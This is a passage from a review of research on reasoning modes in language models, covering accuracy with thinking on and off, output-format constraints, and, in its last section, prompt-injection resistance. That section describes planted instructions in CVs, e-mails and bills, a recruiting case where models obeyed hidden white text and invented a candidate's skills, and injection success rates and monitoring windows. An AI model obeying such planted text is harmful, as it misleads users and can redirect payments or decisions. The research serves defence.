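The two models that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens with thinking off gained the most from turning it on. (One of them, gpt-oss-20B, has effort levels instead of an off switch, so its lowest level presumably served as "off".) The other four wrote thousands of tokens even with thinking off, and some of that text was probably reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found direct evidence of this in Qwen3-8B. With thinking off, the model's answers to math and science questions still contained words that mark reflection, and a judge classed them as implicit reasoning. The answers of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model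 contained none.

The effect of thinking on Qwen3.5-9B also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 70.0%, but that is a gain of only five problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.5%, a difference of three questions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it fell from 35.9% to 21.6%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Traces that hit a length limit could explain the drop.

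*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on the same 2,415 questions about images, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy for 24 of the models, with a median gain of 6.4 points. GPT-5.5 gained the most, at 15.7 points, while the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, lost 2.1 points. The researchers chose many of the questions because models had answered them badly with thinking off, so the gains may be larger than on a typical set.

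The results also show that models differ in how much they still reason in their answers with thinking off. In that setting, 47% of Kimi-K2.6's answers contained visible drafting or self-correction, compared with 0.3% of GPT-5.5's. Kimi-K2.6 gained only 6.7 points from thinking, while the three models with the largest gains each drafted or self-corrected visibly in fewer than 9% of their answers. Reasoning in the answer may therefore provide some of the same benefit as thinking, although the models differ in many other ways.

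Newer results partly revise the idea that reasoning helps only with mathematics and symbols. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested recall of facts, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Such questions need no calculation, yet frontier models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only when they reasoned first. The paper attributes this to reasoning helping the model retrieve facts it has already stored. Sprague and colleagues averaged over non-symbolic tasks, which could have hidden such cases, and they tested models that predate this generation of reasoning training.

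Reasoning can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with thinking off and on. Some answers that were right with thinking off became wrong with it on. The paper attributes these errors to the model confusing similar entities or elaborating on weak associations. An overall score shows only the net effect of these losses and the facts that reasoning recovers.

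Some symbolic tasks show no gain either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, and Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when its prompt contained one worked example. Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes on four tasks it had nearly mastered. A model that already performs these operations reliably has little to gain from writing out steps.

The evidence is mixed for judgements about people. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on questions about what characters know and believe. The reasoning models scored higher on one benchmark, lower in every pairing on another, and lower in most pairings on a third. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to judge arguments by formal validity even where everyday reasoning would accept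 them. Both papers compare separately trained models, so the differences may come from training on mathematics and logic rather than from the reasoning trace.

### When longer reasoning does not help

A model that benefits from some reasoning may gain nothing from more. The clearest case is factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models at several reasoning lengths without access to outside sources. Accuracy hardly changed when o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but no further at high effort.

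Wrong answers often became more common as reasoning lengthened. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's rate of wrong answers rose by 25 points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. In one trace, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the year, and invented support for it. Accuracy doesn't capture this change, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" score the same.

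The researchers explain the ceiling with an argument from information theory. Reasoning only processes what is in the question and the model's weights, and a question about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, contains no clue to the answer. If the weights also lack the fact, reasoning cannot supply it. The gains in recall from turning thinking on are compatible with this argument, because a fact can be in the weights but hard to retrieve directly. Zhao and colleagues note that thinking can outperform no thinking even where more thinking adds nothing.

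On other tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models they had two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits they had. The prompts also included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to 85–90% when asked to reason more. With irrelevant Python code instead of the statements, more reasoning lowered its accuracy to about 80% but improved o3's.

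The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest traces to 30% among its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because confusion can lengthen a trace just as a longer trace can cause confusion. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way. Longer reasoning also did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so these losses depend on tasks that the researchers built to provoke them.

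Distractors also lower the accuracy of models that reason by default. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam. Those that reasoned by default scored 66.5%, against 44.3% for those with no reasoning mode, but an irrelevant detail in the question lowered every group's score by 11 to 14 points.

Reasoning can add little accuracy on very easy questions. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 422 questions that four small ordinary models always answered correctly. Most large reasoning models also scored above 99%, but reasoning models as a group wrote 13.8 times as much text as the ordinary ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 scored only 81.5%, but it was much smaller than the ordinary models, so its errors can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Qwen3-8B allows a fairer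 comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. It was almost perfect in both modes, but used about 90 tokens with thinking off and 658 with it on.

Reasoning can also lower accuracy when the token budget is too small. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a vision-language model on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. The model scored 68.9% with thinking off. With thinking on, it scored 61.6% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 67.7% with 2,000, 72.3% with 4,000, 75.2% with 8,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. Depending on the budget tested, the measured effect of thinking ranges from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about seven.

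### Training with and without a think segment

The experiments so far change how a finished model answers, but a developer also has to decide whether to train a model to reason every time. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained some small vision-language models to always write a think segment and others with the option of leaving it empty. They first fine-tuned the second kind on examples with half of the reasoning randomly deleted, then trained both kinds by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

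| Task and model size | Before training | Always thinking | Free to skip thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, 3B | 64.0% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| Geometry, 3B | 36% | 37% | 51% |
| Geometry, 7B | 38% | 44% | 61% |

The models that could skip thinking were more accurate and wrote 65% to 90% less. But they had also received the extra fine-tuning, on reasoning that the base model had written from the correct answers. The always-thinking models got an equivalent stage only in a separate phone-navigation task, so the geometry gains could come from the fine-tuning as much as from the freedom to skip. On the navigation task, after fine-tuning alone, 14.5% of answers were correct only when the model did not think.

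Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *RLVER*, training the same 7B model to comfort a simulated user with or without a required think segment. They scored the model by the user's final mood on a scale of 0 to 100. With PPO, another reinforcement learning method, the model scored 79.2 with the segment and 61.7 without it. With GRPO, the scores were 72.0 and 68.3. The untrained model had scored 13.3, so most of the improvement did not depend on the think segment. The training prompts also differed in more than the tags. The prompt with the segment included an instruction to consider emotionally intelligent strategies, while the other included an instruction to reply briefly and casually.

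## What happens when the reasoning itself must follow a format

Think tags leave the text between them free, but many programs ask for more structure than that. They need output in JSON, a notation that stores information in named fields, and they often make the reasoning one of those fields. For the sum (38 + 47) × 6 − 129, a model might have to return this:

```
{"reasoning": "38 + 47 = 85. 85 × 6 = 510. 510 − 129 = 381.", "answer": 381}
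```

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study, reported that models reasoned less accurately in structured formats, even when the schema had only a reasoning field followed by an answer field, which should preserve the benefit of writing down intermediate results. Later studies disagree about the size of the loss, its cause and which models it affects.

### The format tax and constrained decoding

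Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss as a difference between two scores on the same task:

$$\text{Format tax} = \text{Accuracy}_{\text{free}} - \text{Accuracy}_{\text{formatted}}$$

If a model gets 90% right in free text and 84% in JSON, the tax, or loss in accuracy, is six percentage points. A negative tax means that the format improved accuracy.

The loss can enter in two ways. The request for a format, which is part of the prompt, can change how the model reasons. Constrained decoding, which many providers use to guarantee valid output, can also change which tokens the model is able to write. At each step the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then rescales the rest:

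$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{Z_t}$$

Here *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability of the valid tokens. Suppose a model has worked through a sum and is about to fill in a numeric answer field. For simplicity, treat each possible answer as one token. The model assigns 60% to "381", 15% to "375" and 25% to the number written in words, which the field does not allow. Masking removes the written-out number, and dividing by *Z<sub>t</sub>* = 0.75 raises "381" to 80% and "375" to 20%.

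Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this holds generally. If the prompt *x* and the reasoning *R* are fixed, and the format allows the correct answer *Y\**, then

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

because no *Z<sub>t</sub>* exceeds 1. Masking the answer alone therefore cannot make the correct answer less likely. The proof does not cover reasoning written inside the constrained output, where the mask can remove good steps as well as bad ones. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used, for example, does not allow angle brackets within the text, so a model under that constraint cannot write "x < 3" in its reasoning.

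### How much of the loss comes from the request

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models. They asked for output in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with separate fields or sections for the reasoning and the answer. The tasks were the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and a set of writing assignments.

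Testing six open models on three reasoning tasks, with four formats and two decoder settings, gave 144 comparisons with free text. Accuracy differed significantly in 76 of them, and in 72 of those it was lower with the format. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences. Losses were most common on MATH-500, where they appeared in 40 of 48 comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant difference in either direction, but with 198 questions, differences of a few points are hard to detect.

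To separate the effect of the format request from that of the mask, the researchers kept the prompt the same and switched the mask on or off. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

Requiring a format seems to reduce accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning. In 71% of about 110,000 paired outputs, the formatted version was shorter than the free-text one, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free text became wrong most often where the format changed the length most, in either direction. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model loses accuracy when it writes down fewer of the steps it needs.

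Scoring errors can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost when a model must follow a format. Lee and colleagues first graded MATH-500 with a program that extracted each answer, but it missed correct answers written in unfamiliar markup. When they used a language model to compare the answers instead, the average loss on that benchmark fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

Scoring also explains why Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding often raised accuracy. They counted an answer as wrong if the output did not match the required format exactly, even if it was a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code block. Under that rule, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON, and 86.7% once the decoder enforced the schema. A program that accepts only valid JSON would get the same improvement, but the model had not become better at arithmetic. Lee and colleagues searched the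 raw text for an answer whenever parsing failed. They found that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy slightly.

The decoder's share also varies by model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, concludes that the accuracy loss comes from the decoder and not from the request. Lee and colleagues' averages suggest the opposite, but the average of 1.6 points is a poor guide to any one model, because enforcing the format mattered a great deal for some of them. Asking SmolLM3-3B for JSON lowered its MATH-500 score by 11.9 points, and enforcing JSON raised the loss to 22.8. Asking GPT-5.4-nano for XML barely affected its mathematics score, but enforcing XML lowered the score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."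 The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it on constrained JSON and not on other grammars.

### Reasoning freely first

If accuracy drops because the model reasons and formats at the same time, separating the two should prevent the drop. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, two-pass generation, the model answers in free text from a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and a second call converts that answer to the required format. In the second, the model runs with thinking on, so it reasons in free text before writing its formatted answer.

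| Compared with formatted output in one pass, thinking off | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 | +6.8 points |
| Thinking on | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 | +9.2 points |

Part of the gain from thinking is unrelated to the format, because a reasoning trace would also have improved many of the free-text answers. Comparing free-text and formatted answers with thinking on for both isolates the format's effect on accuracy. The six open models' average changes on the three tasks ranged from −11 to +3 points with thinking off, and from −3 to +8 with thinking on. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned formatting, so the models mostly left it until they wrote the answer.

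Two-pass outputs often scored slightly higher than the free text they came from, which reformatting alone should not cause. The second call may have corrected some answers or made them easier for the scoring program to find, and these effects probably account for some of the apparent recovery.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a single-pass version that uses less compute, in which the model reasons in free text and the decoder enforces JSON only for the final answer. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned first. The gap for Qwen3.5-27B was only 2.4 points, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. Separating reasoning from formatting thus mattered most for models that did badly when they had to do both at once.

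Separating writing from formatting also helps. When Qwen3-32B had to write directly in LaTeX, a judge's quality score fell by 6.8 points. The drop was 7.8 points when the researchers stripped out the markup before judging, so the text itself had become worse. Writing and formatting in two separate passes reduced the loss to half a point. Thinking did not help, perhaps because the model still had to compose its prose inside the markup.

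A reasoning field can also improve accuracy when it makes a model reason more. With one version of the prompt, Nvidia's nemotron3-nano answered logic puzzles in free text with a median of 160 tokens. When the XML version added a reasoning tag to fill, the median rose above 2,000 tokens and accuracy rose by 20.5 points. The tag remedied the short answers in this case but was not a general aid to reasoning. The other two unconstrained XML prompts changed puzzle accuracy by +0.9 and −4.1 points, and the prompt that had helped with puzzles lowered the model's mathematics score by 44.9 points.

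### Longer schemas and smaller token limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a format much more detailed than the two-field schema on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The 1,774-character prompt required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty and list every known value with its unit and role. The model then had to name each operation it would need and give a description, inputs, a result and a check for every step.

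Such a prompt differs from "think step by step" in content as well as format, so Fan added a control prompt for the same analysis in ordinary prose under headings. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

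Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, scored 8.0 points lower with the longer instructions and another 28.2 points lower when it had to follow them in JSON. Fan attributes the second drop to the format, but JSON's field names, quotation marks and brackets also use tokens, so the two versions may have differed in length as well as syntax.

A second experiment varied the schema on the same problems.

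| Required output | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, no schema | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer field only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning and answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Approach, list of steps and answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Detailed schema | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

The detailed schema lowered all three models' scores substantially, but a single reasoning field did not measurably lower any of them. GPT-4o's score of 17.0% with only an answer field has a different cause, since that schema gave it nowhere to reason. Haiku's score did not fall with that schema, possibly because it wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction.

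Fan attributes the losses to the capacity a model uses to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and the order of fields, which leaves less for the problem unless the model has capacity to spare. For Haiku, however, most of the loss came from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per output, and raising the limit restored most of the accuracy.

| Haiku 4.5's output | Token limit | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
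|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Detailed JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Detailed JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

The higher limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 lost points (87%). At the lowest limit, 49 of Haiku's outputs were truncated, and these accounted for 45 of its about 47 wrong answers. Verma measured the same effect without JSON. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 52% to 93% when the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

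GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for the idea of spare capacity. None of its outputs reached the limit, yet it lost 28.0 points, and raising the limit barely helped. The detailed schema may also lower accuracy by making a model list its operations before it has calculated anything, which could commit it to a bad plan. The prose control had the same requirement and accounted for 8.6 of the 28.0 points, so listing operations first cannot explain the whole loss.

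Sonnet may not be as unaffected by the format as the first table suggests. When Fan later repeated the detailed-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic served the model, which outsiders cannot check. If that explanation is wrong, the repeat results contradict the claim that strong models can follow the format without losing accuracy.

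### Delayed formatting and forced function calls

Fan also tested whether delaying the format restores accuracy within one response. The prompt told the model to solve the problem in natural language and then reformat the solution as JSON. The share of the loss that this recovers is

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{Delayed} - \text{Simultaneous}}{\text{Free} - \text{Simultaneous}}$$

In this experiment, Haiku scored 89.0% with free reasoning, 82.0% with delayed formatting and 54.3% with simultaneous formatting. Delaying the formatting therefore recovered 27.7 of the 34.7 points lost to simultaneous formatting, or about 80%. GPT-4o-mini recovered 87% of its loss. GPT-4o recovered more than 100%, because it scored higher with delayed formatting than with free reasoning.

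These percentages probably overstate the effect of the delay, because the delayed prompt also used a much shorter schema that asked only for a restatement, a list of steps and the final answer. In the schema experiment, Haiku scored 86.0% with a schema of similar size and no delay, so the shorter schema could explain Haiku's whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with that schema and 56.7% with delayed formatting, so the delay itself probably helped that model. Fan ran the two experiments separately, so small differences between them are unreliable.

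Function calls can leave a model no room to reason. In a function call, the model returns arguments for a program to use instead of a reply for a person to read. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to make a function call, it wrote only the arguments, its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model made one on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%.

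The call itself did not cause the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, which can write text before its call in the same response, scored 88% that way, about the same as with free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when Fan gave it one turn to reason and another to make the call.

### Why two papers disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.1 points higher on MATH-500 when asked for JSON. Fan reports a loss of 36.2 points for the same model. The two experiments differed in problem difficulty, schema length and output limit.

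Difficulty by itself explains little of the schemas' effect on accuracy. Haiku scored 91.8% in free text on MATH-500 and 88.7% on Fan's problems, so the second set was only slightly harder for it. The two-field schema did not lower its accuracy on those same hard problems. Difficulty matters indirectly, because harder problems need longer solutions. Haiku scored 96.0% on GSM8K both with the detailed schema and with free reasoning.

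The large loss appeared only when a long schema was combined with a low token limit. When Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, Fan's detailed schema lowered Haiku's accuracy by 4.7 points, or about five problems out of 100. Three runs of the same 100 problems cannot show whether such a small loss would occur on other problems.

Haiku was also at greater risk of hitting the limit than Sonnet. On the problems both models solved with free reasoning, Haiku's median solution took 665 tokens and Sonnet's took 94. The two were almost equally accurate in free text, so a model's accuracy there does not show how well it will perform with a detailed schema.

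The papers still disagree about whether requiring a format makes the best models less accurate. When Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 the detailed schema on 133 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. That difference of seven problems is not statistically significant. It became significant only when Fan pooled the result with one from GPQA Diamond, which Fan decided to do after seeing the data. With thinking on, Opus scored 94.7% in JSON.

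### A causal analysis that found little effect

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used causal inference to test whether formats change answers. One motive was a dispute over the paper *Let Me Speak Freely?*, whose experiments Will Kurt had repeated. He found that structured output improved accuracy, and he blamed the paper's contrary result on prompts that differed in more than the format.

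Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, another notation for named fields. They used a template to convert each prompt from one format to another, keeping the same two fields for reasoning and answer. They also varied the instructions, compared the formats question by question and combined the results. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

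The 48 scenarios come from only 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each judged at two significance thresholds. The format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% threshold, where chance alone would produce about two. The effects went in different directions. YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%, while JSON lowered accuracy on a task about tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.

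A lack of significant effects does not show that formats are harmless in general. GPT-4o scored at least 94% in free text on three of the tasks, which leaves little room to detect a loss on problems that need long reasoning. The schema was also light, and Fan likewise found no loss for GPT-4o with a light schema. The smaller models Yuan and colleagues tested showed an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, consistent with the losses Lee and colleagues measured in open models.

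### Light tags and detailed schemas

A pair of reasoning tags is also a format, though a simple one. The XML format in *The Format Tax* has one tag for reasoning and one for the answer, much like the think and answer tags that some prompts request. With thinking off and no constraint on the decoder, asking for this format lowered the six open models' MATH-500 scores by 4 to 14 points. When those models first wrote a trace in the think segment they were trained to use, the same request changed their scores by two points or less on average. Adding tags through the prompt can therefore lower accuracy, especially with a small open model.

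Detailed schemas carry more risk, and the evidence does not show that their extra fields improve mathematical reasoning. If a program needs many fields, it is safer to let the model reason in free text and then fill them in, with a token limit large enough for both. Function calls should likewise follow a thinking segment or ordinary text. Evaluators comparing formats also need to report how many outputs reached the limit, because a truncated JSON object can receive the same score as a failure of reasoning.

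## Whether reasoning helps an agent resist an injection, and when the agent decides

A model that reasons before it acts can notice that a line on a web page is not part of the user's request, but it can also reason its way into obeying that line. Developers and researchers have measured attack success with thinking on and off for about a dozen models, and found that turning thinking on can raise or lower it by a large amount.

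### Why reasoning could protect a model or expose it

Reasoning may protect an agent (a model that acts by calling tools such as a browser or a payment system) because what the agent writes in its trace can affect what it does next. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an e-mail that contains a planted request to forward a file. With thinking on, the agent can first write that the user asked only for a summary, and that sentence can then steer its next tool call. With thinking off, it has to choose that call almost at once. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI paper, measured how attack success changed as models spent more computation on reasoning, including under prompt injection. More computation could make models more robust, but in several areas it did not.

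Reasoning may also weaken an agent's resistance through the same mechanism. If the agent writes early on that the injected line is probably a note from the user, the rest of the trace builds on that mistake. A longer trace also gives an attacker more opportunities, according to *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). Many models now call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so an attacker who controls a tool's output can influence what follows without seeing the trace.

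### A recruiting test and a comparison of model pairs

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) examines how reasoning changes the way a model complies. Wirth gave a job description for a data scientist and three invented CVs to two versions of Qwen 3 30B, one trained to reason and one not. The strongest candidate had a PhD in computational linguistics. The weakest, Jonas Becker, had a business degree and had worked as a supermarket cashier. Both models initially recommended the candidate with the PhD, but both switched to Becker after Wirth added white text on a white background to his CV telling the model to choose him.

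In its letter, the standard model credited Becker with Python experience that his CV did not mention. The reasoning model invented no technical skills. It pointed out that the job was in Mannheim and argued that Becker, as a native German speaker, would fit in best. A recruiter who checked the letters against the CV would find the false claim about Python more easily than the weakness in the argument about language.

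A more complicated injection told the models to present specific weaknesses as strengths, including a mediocre degree grade. The standard model left the grade out. The reasoning model praised the grade as a "rejection of grade inflation", but it also wrote in the letter that Becker's basic SQL had been "reframed as" efficient data architecture, which revealed the instruction.

Both models obeyed the injection, and Wirth did not measure how often they would, so the study cannot show whether reasoning raises or lowers the attack success rate. The two models also had different training. The study's main contribution is to show a harm that a success rate misses, because a persuasive letter and an obviously false one each count as one success.

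*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one in each of three families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama), using 35 automated attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. For attacks in the prompt-injection category, the rates were 58.2% and 67.4%. That difference came entirely from Qwen and Llama, where the reasoning model's rate was 14 points lower in each case. The rates for the two DeepSeek models were nearly the same.

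Other attacks produced much larger differences. An automated method that refines a jailbreak over many steps succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 3.7% against DeepSeek-V3. With Llama, the same method worked less often on the reasoning model than on the ordinary one. Attempts to elicit malicious web scripts succeeded 33.1% of the time against ordinary models and 4.4% against reasoning models.

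These results provide little evidence about indirect injection, because the attacks were in the prompt itself and 17 of the 35 were versions of one role-play jailbreak. The pairs were also poorly matched, since the Qwen pair compared a coding model with a general reasoning model and the Llama pair differed in size and developer.

### Developers' figures with thinking on and off

Some developers publish attack success rates for one model with thinking on and off, which avoids mismatched pairs. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents with simulated tools come across planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 5% of the time with thinking on and 1% with it off. The card gives no margin of error. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists a rate of 33% but does not separate the two modes.

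The table shows the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, first with thinking on and then with it off. The first three rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and the last three from its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). Anthropic changed some of the attacks and scenarios between the two cards, so only the two numbers within a cell are directly comparable.

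| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.5% / 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0% / 17.4% | 7.1% / 6.2% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.3% / 6.0% | 0.9% / 1.0% |
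| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 0.4% | 3.7% / 4.3% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in nine of the 18 comparisons, raised it in eight and made no difference in one. For Opus 4.8, the effect depended on the task. Thinking cut the rate by more than half in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. The number of browser scenarios with at least one successful attack also rose, from 60 to 81 out of 129, so the increase did not come from a few weak scenarios.

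Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. In computer use, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on and 11 with it off, and all the successes in each mode came from a single scenario.

The February card also reports a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Given 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic said this differed from earlier Claude models, which thinking had made more robust. But in the card's own tables, thinking more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate in computer use and raised the browser rates of both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic was still investigating the Gray Swan result when it published the card, but it had no access to the test scenarios or the model's outputs, which limited what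 it could learn about the attacks responsible.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than thinking. With Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards, which scan incoming content and block dangerous tool calls, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.08% both with and without thinking.

Other developers disclose less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four companies' safety documents in spring 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963 for known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection figure for Gemini 3. Meta had tested its protective software on AgentDojo, but the results reveal little about how well a model resists without that software.

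### Replaying an agent from the moment it reads the injection

An attack's success rate does not show when the agent commits to following the injection. A monitor could detect this commitment before reasoning begins only if the agent commits as soon as it reads the planted text. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the timing by running the same situation many times.

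Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains a planted instruction to send money to another account. The researchers recorded such an episode in AgentDojo and replayed its tool calls up to the exposure state, the step at which the agent first had the planted text in its context. They checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original byte for byte, then let the agent continue freely to the end of the episode, usually eight times with thinking off and four times with thinking on. All runs from one exposure state begin identically, so any difference between them arises afterwards.

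The researchers counted a run as compliant if the agent made a state-changing tool call containing something that identified the attacker, such as an account number. AgentDojo's official test requires the agent to achieve the attacker's whole goal, so a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts only under the researchers' label. They reported both measures, and the figures below use the researchers' label unless stated otherwise.

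### The read-time share

Some exposure states lead to compliance almost every time and others almost never. Let *p(s)* be the probability that the agent complies from state *s*, and let *ȳ* be the average over all states. The read-time share is

$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

The denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from differences between states, which the agent's situation has already fixed when it reads the injection. *V* is 1 if each state either always or never leads to compliance, and 0 if every state has the same probability of compliance.

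For example, suppose two states are equally common, and the agent complies 90% of the time from one and 10% from the other. The average is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. Each state's probability differs from the average by 0.4, so the variance between states is 0.16 and *V* is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A monitor that sees only the context could identify the riskier state but could not predict which runs would depart from each state's usual outcome.

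| Agent | Tasks | Attack success, off → on | Read-time share, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four suites | 42% → 32% | 0.91 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% → 69% | 0.81 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% → 51% | 0.53 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% → 80% | 0.52 → 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% → 12% | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The four suites simulate banking, the Slack messaging service, office work and travel booking. Thinking made both Qwen models more resistant and made Nemotron and Gemini more vulnerable. It made almost no difference to SmolLM3. In a small test of DeepSeek-v4-flash, the agent complied in none of 60 runs without thinking and one of 60 with it, so there was hardly any compliance for thinking to change.

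All the models in the table started from histories that Qwen3-8B had produced with thinking off. This kept the starting points equal, but the other models, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on, continued from actions they might not have taken. The success rates could differ if each model ran its episodes from the beginning.

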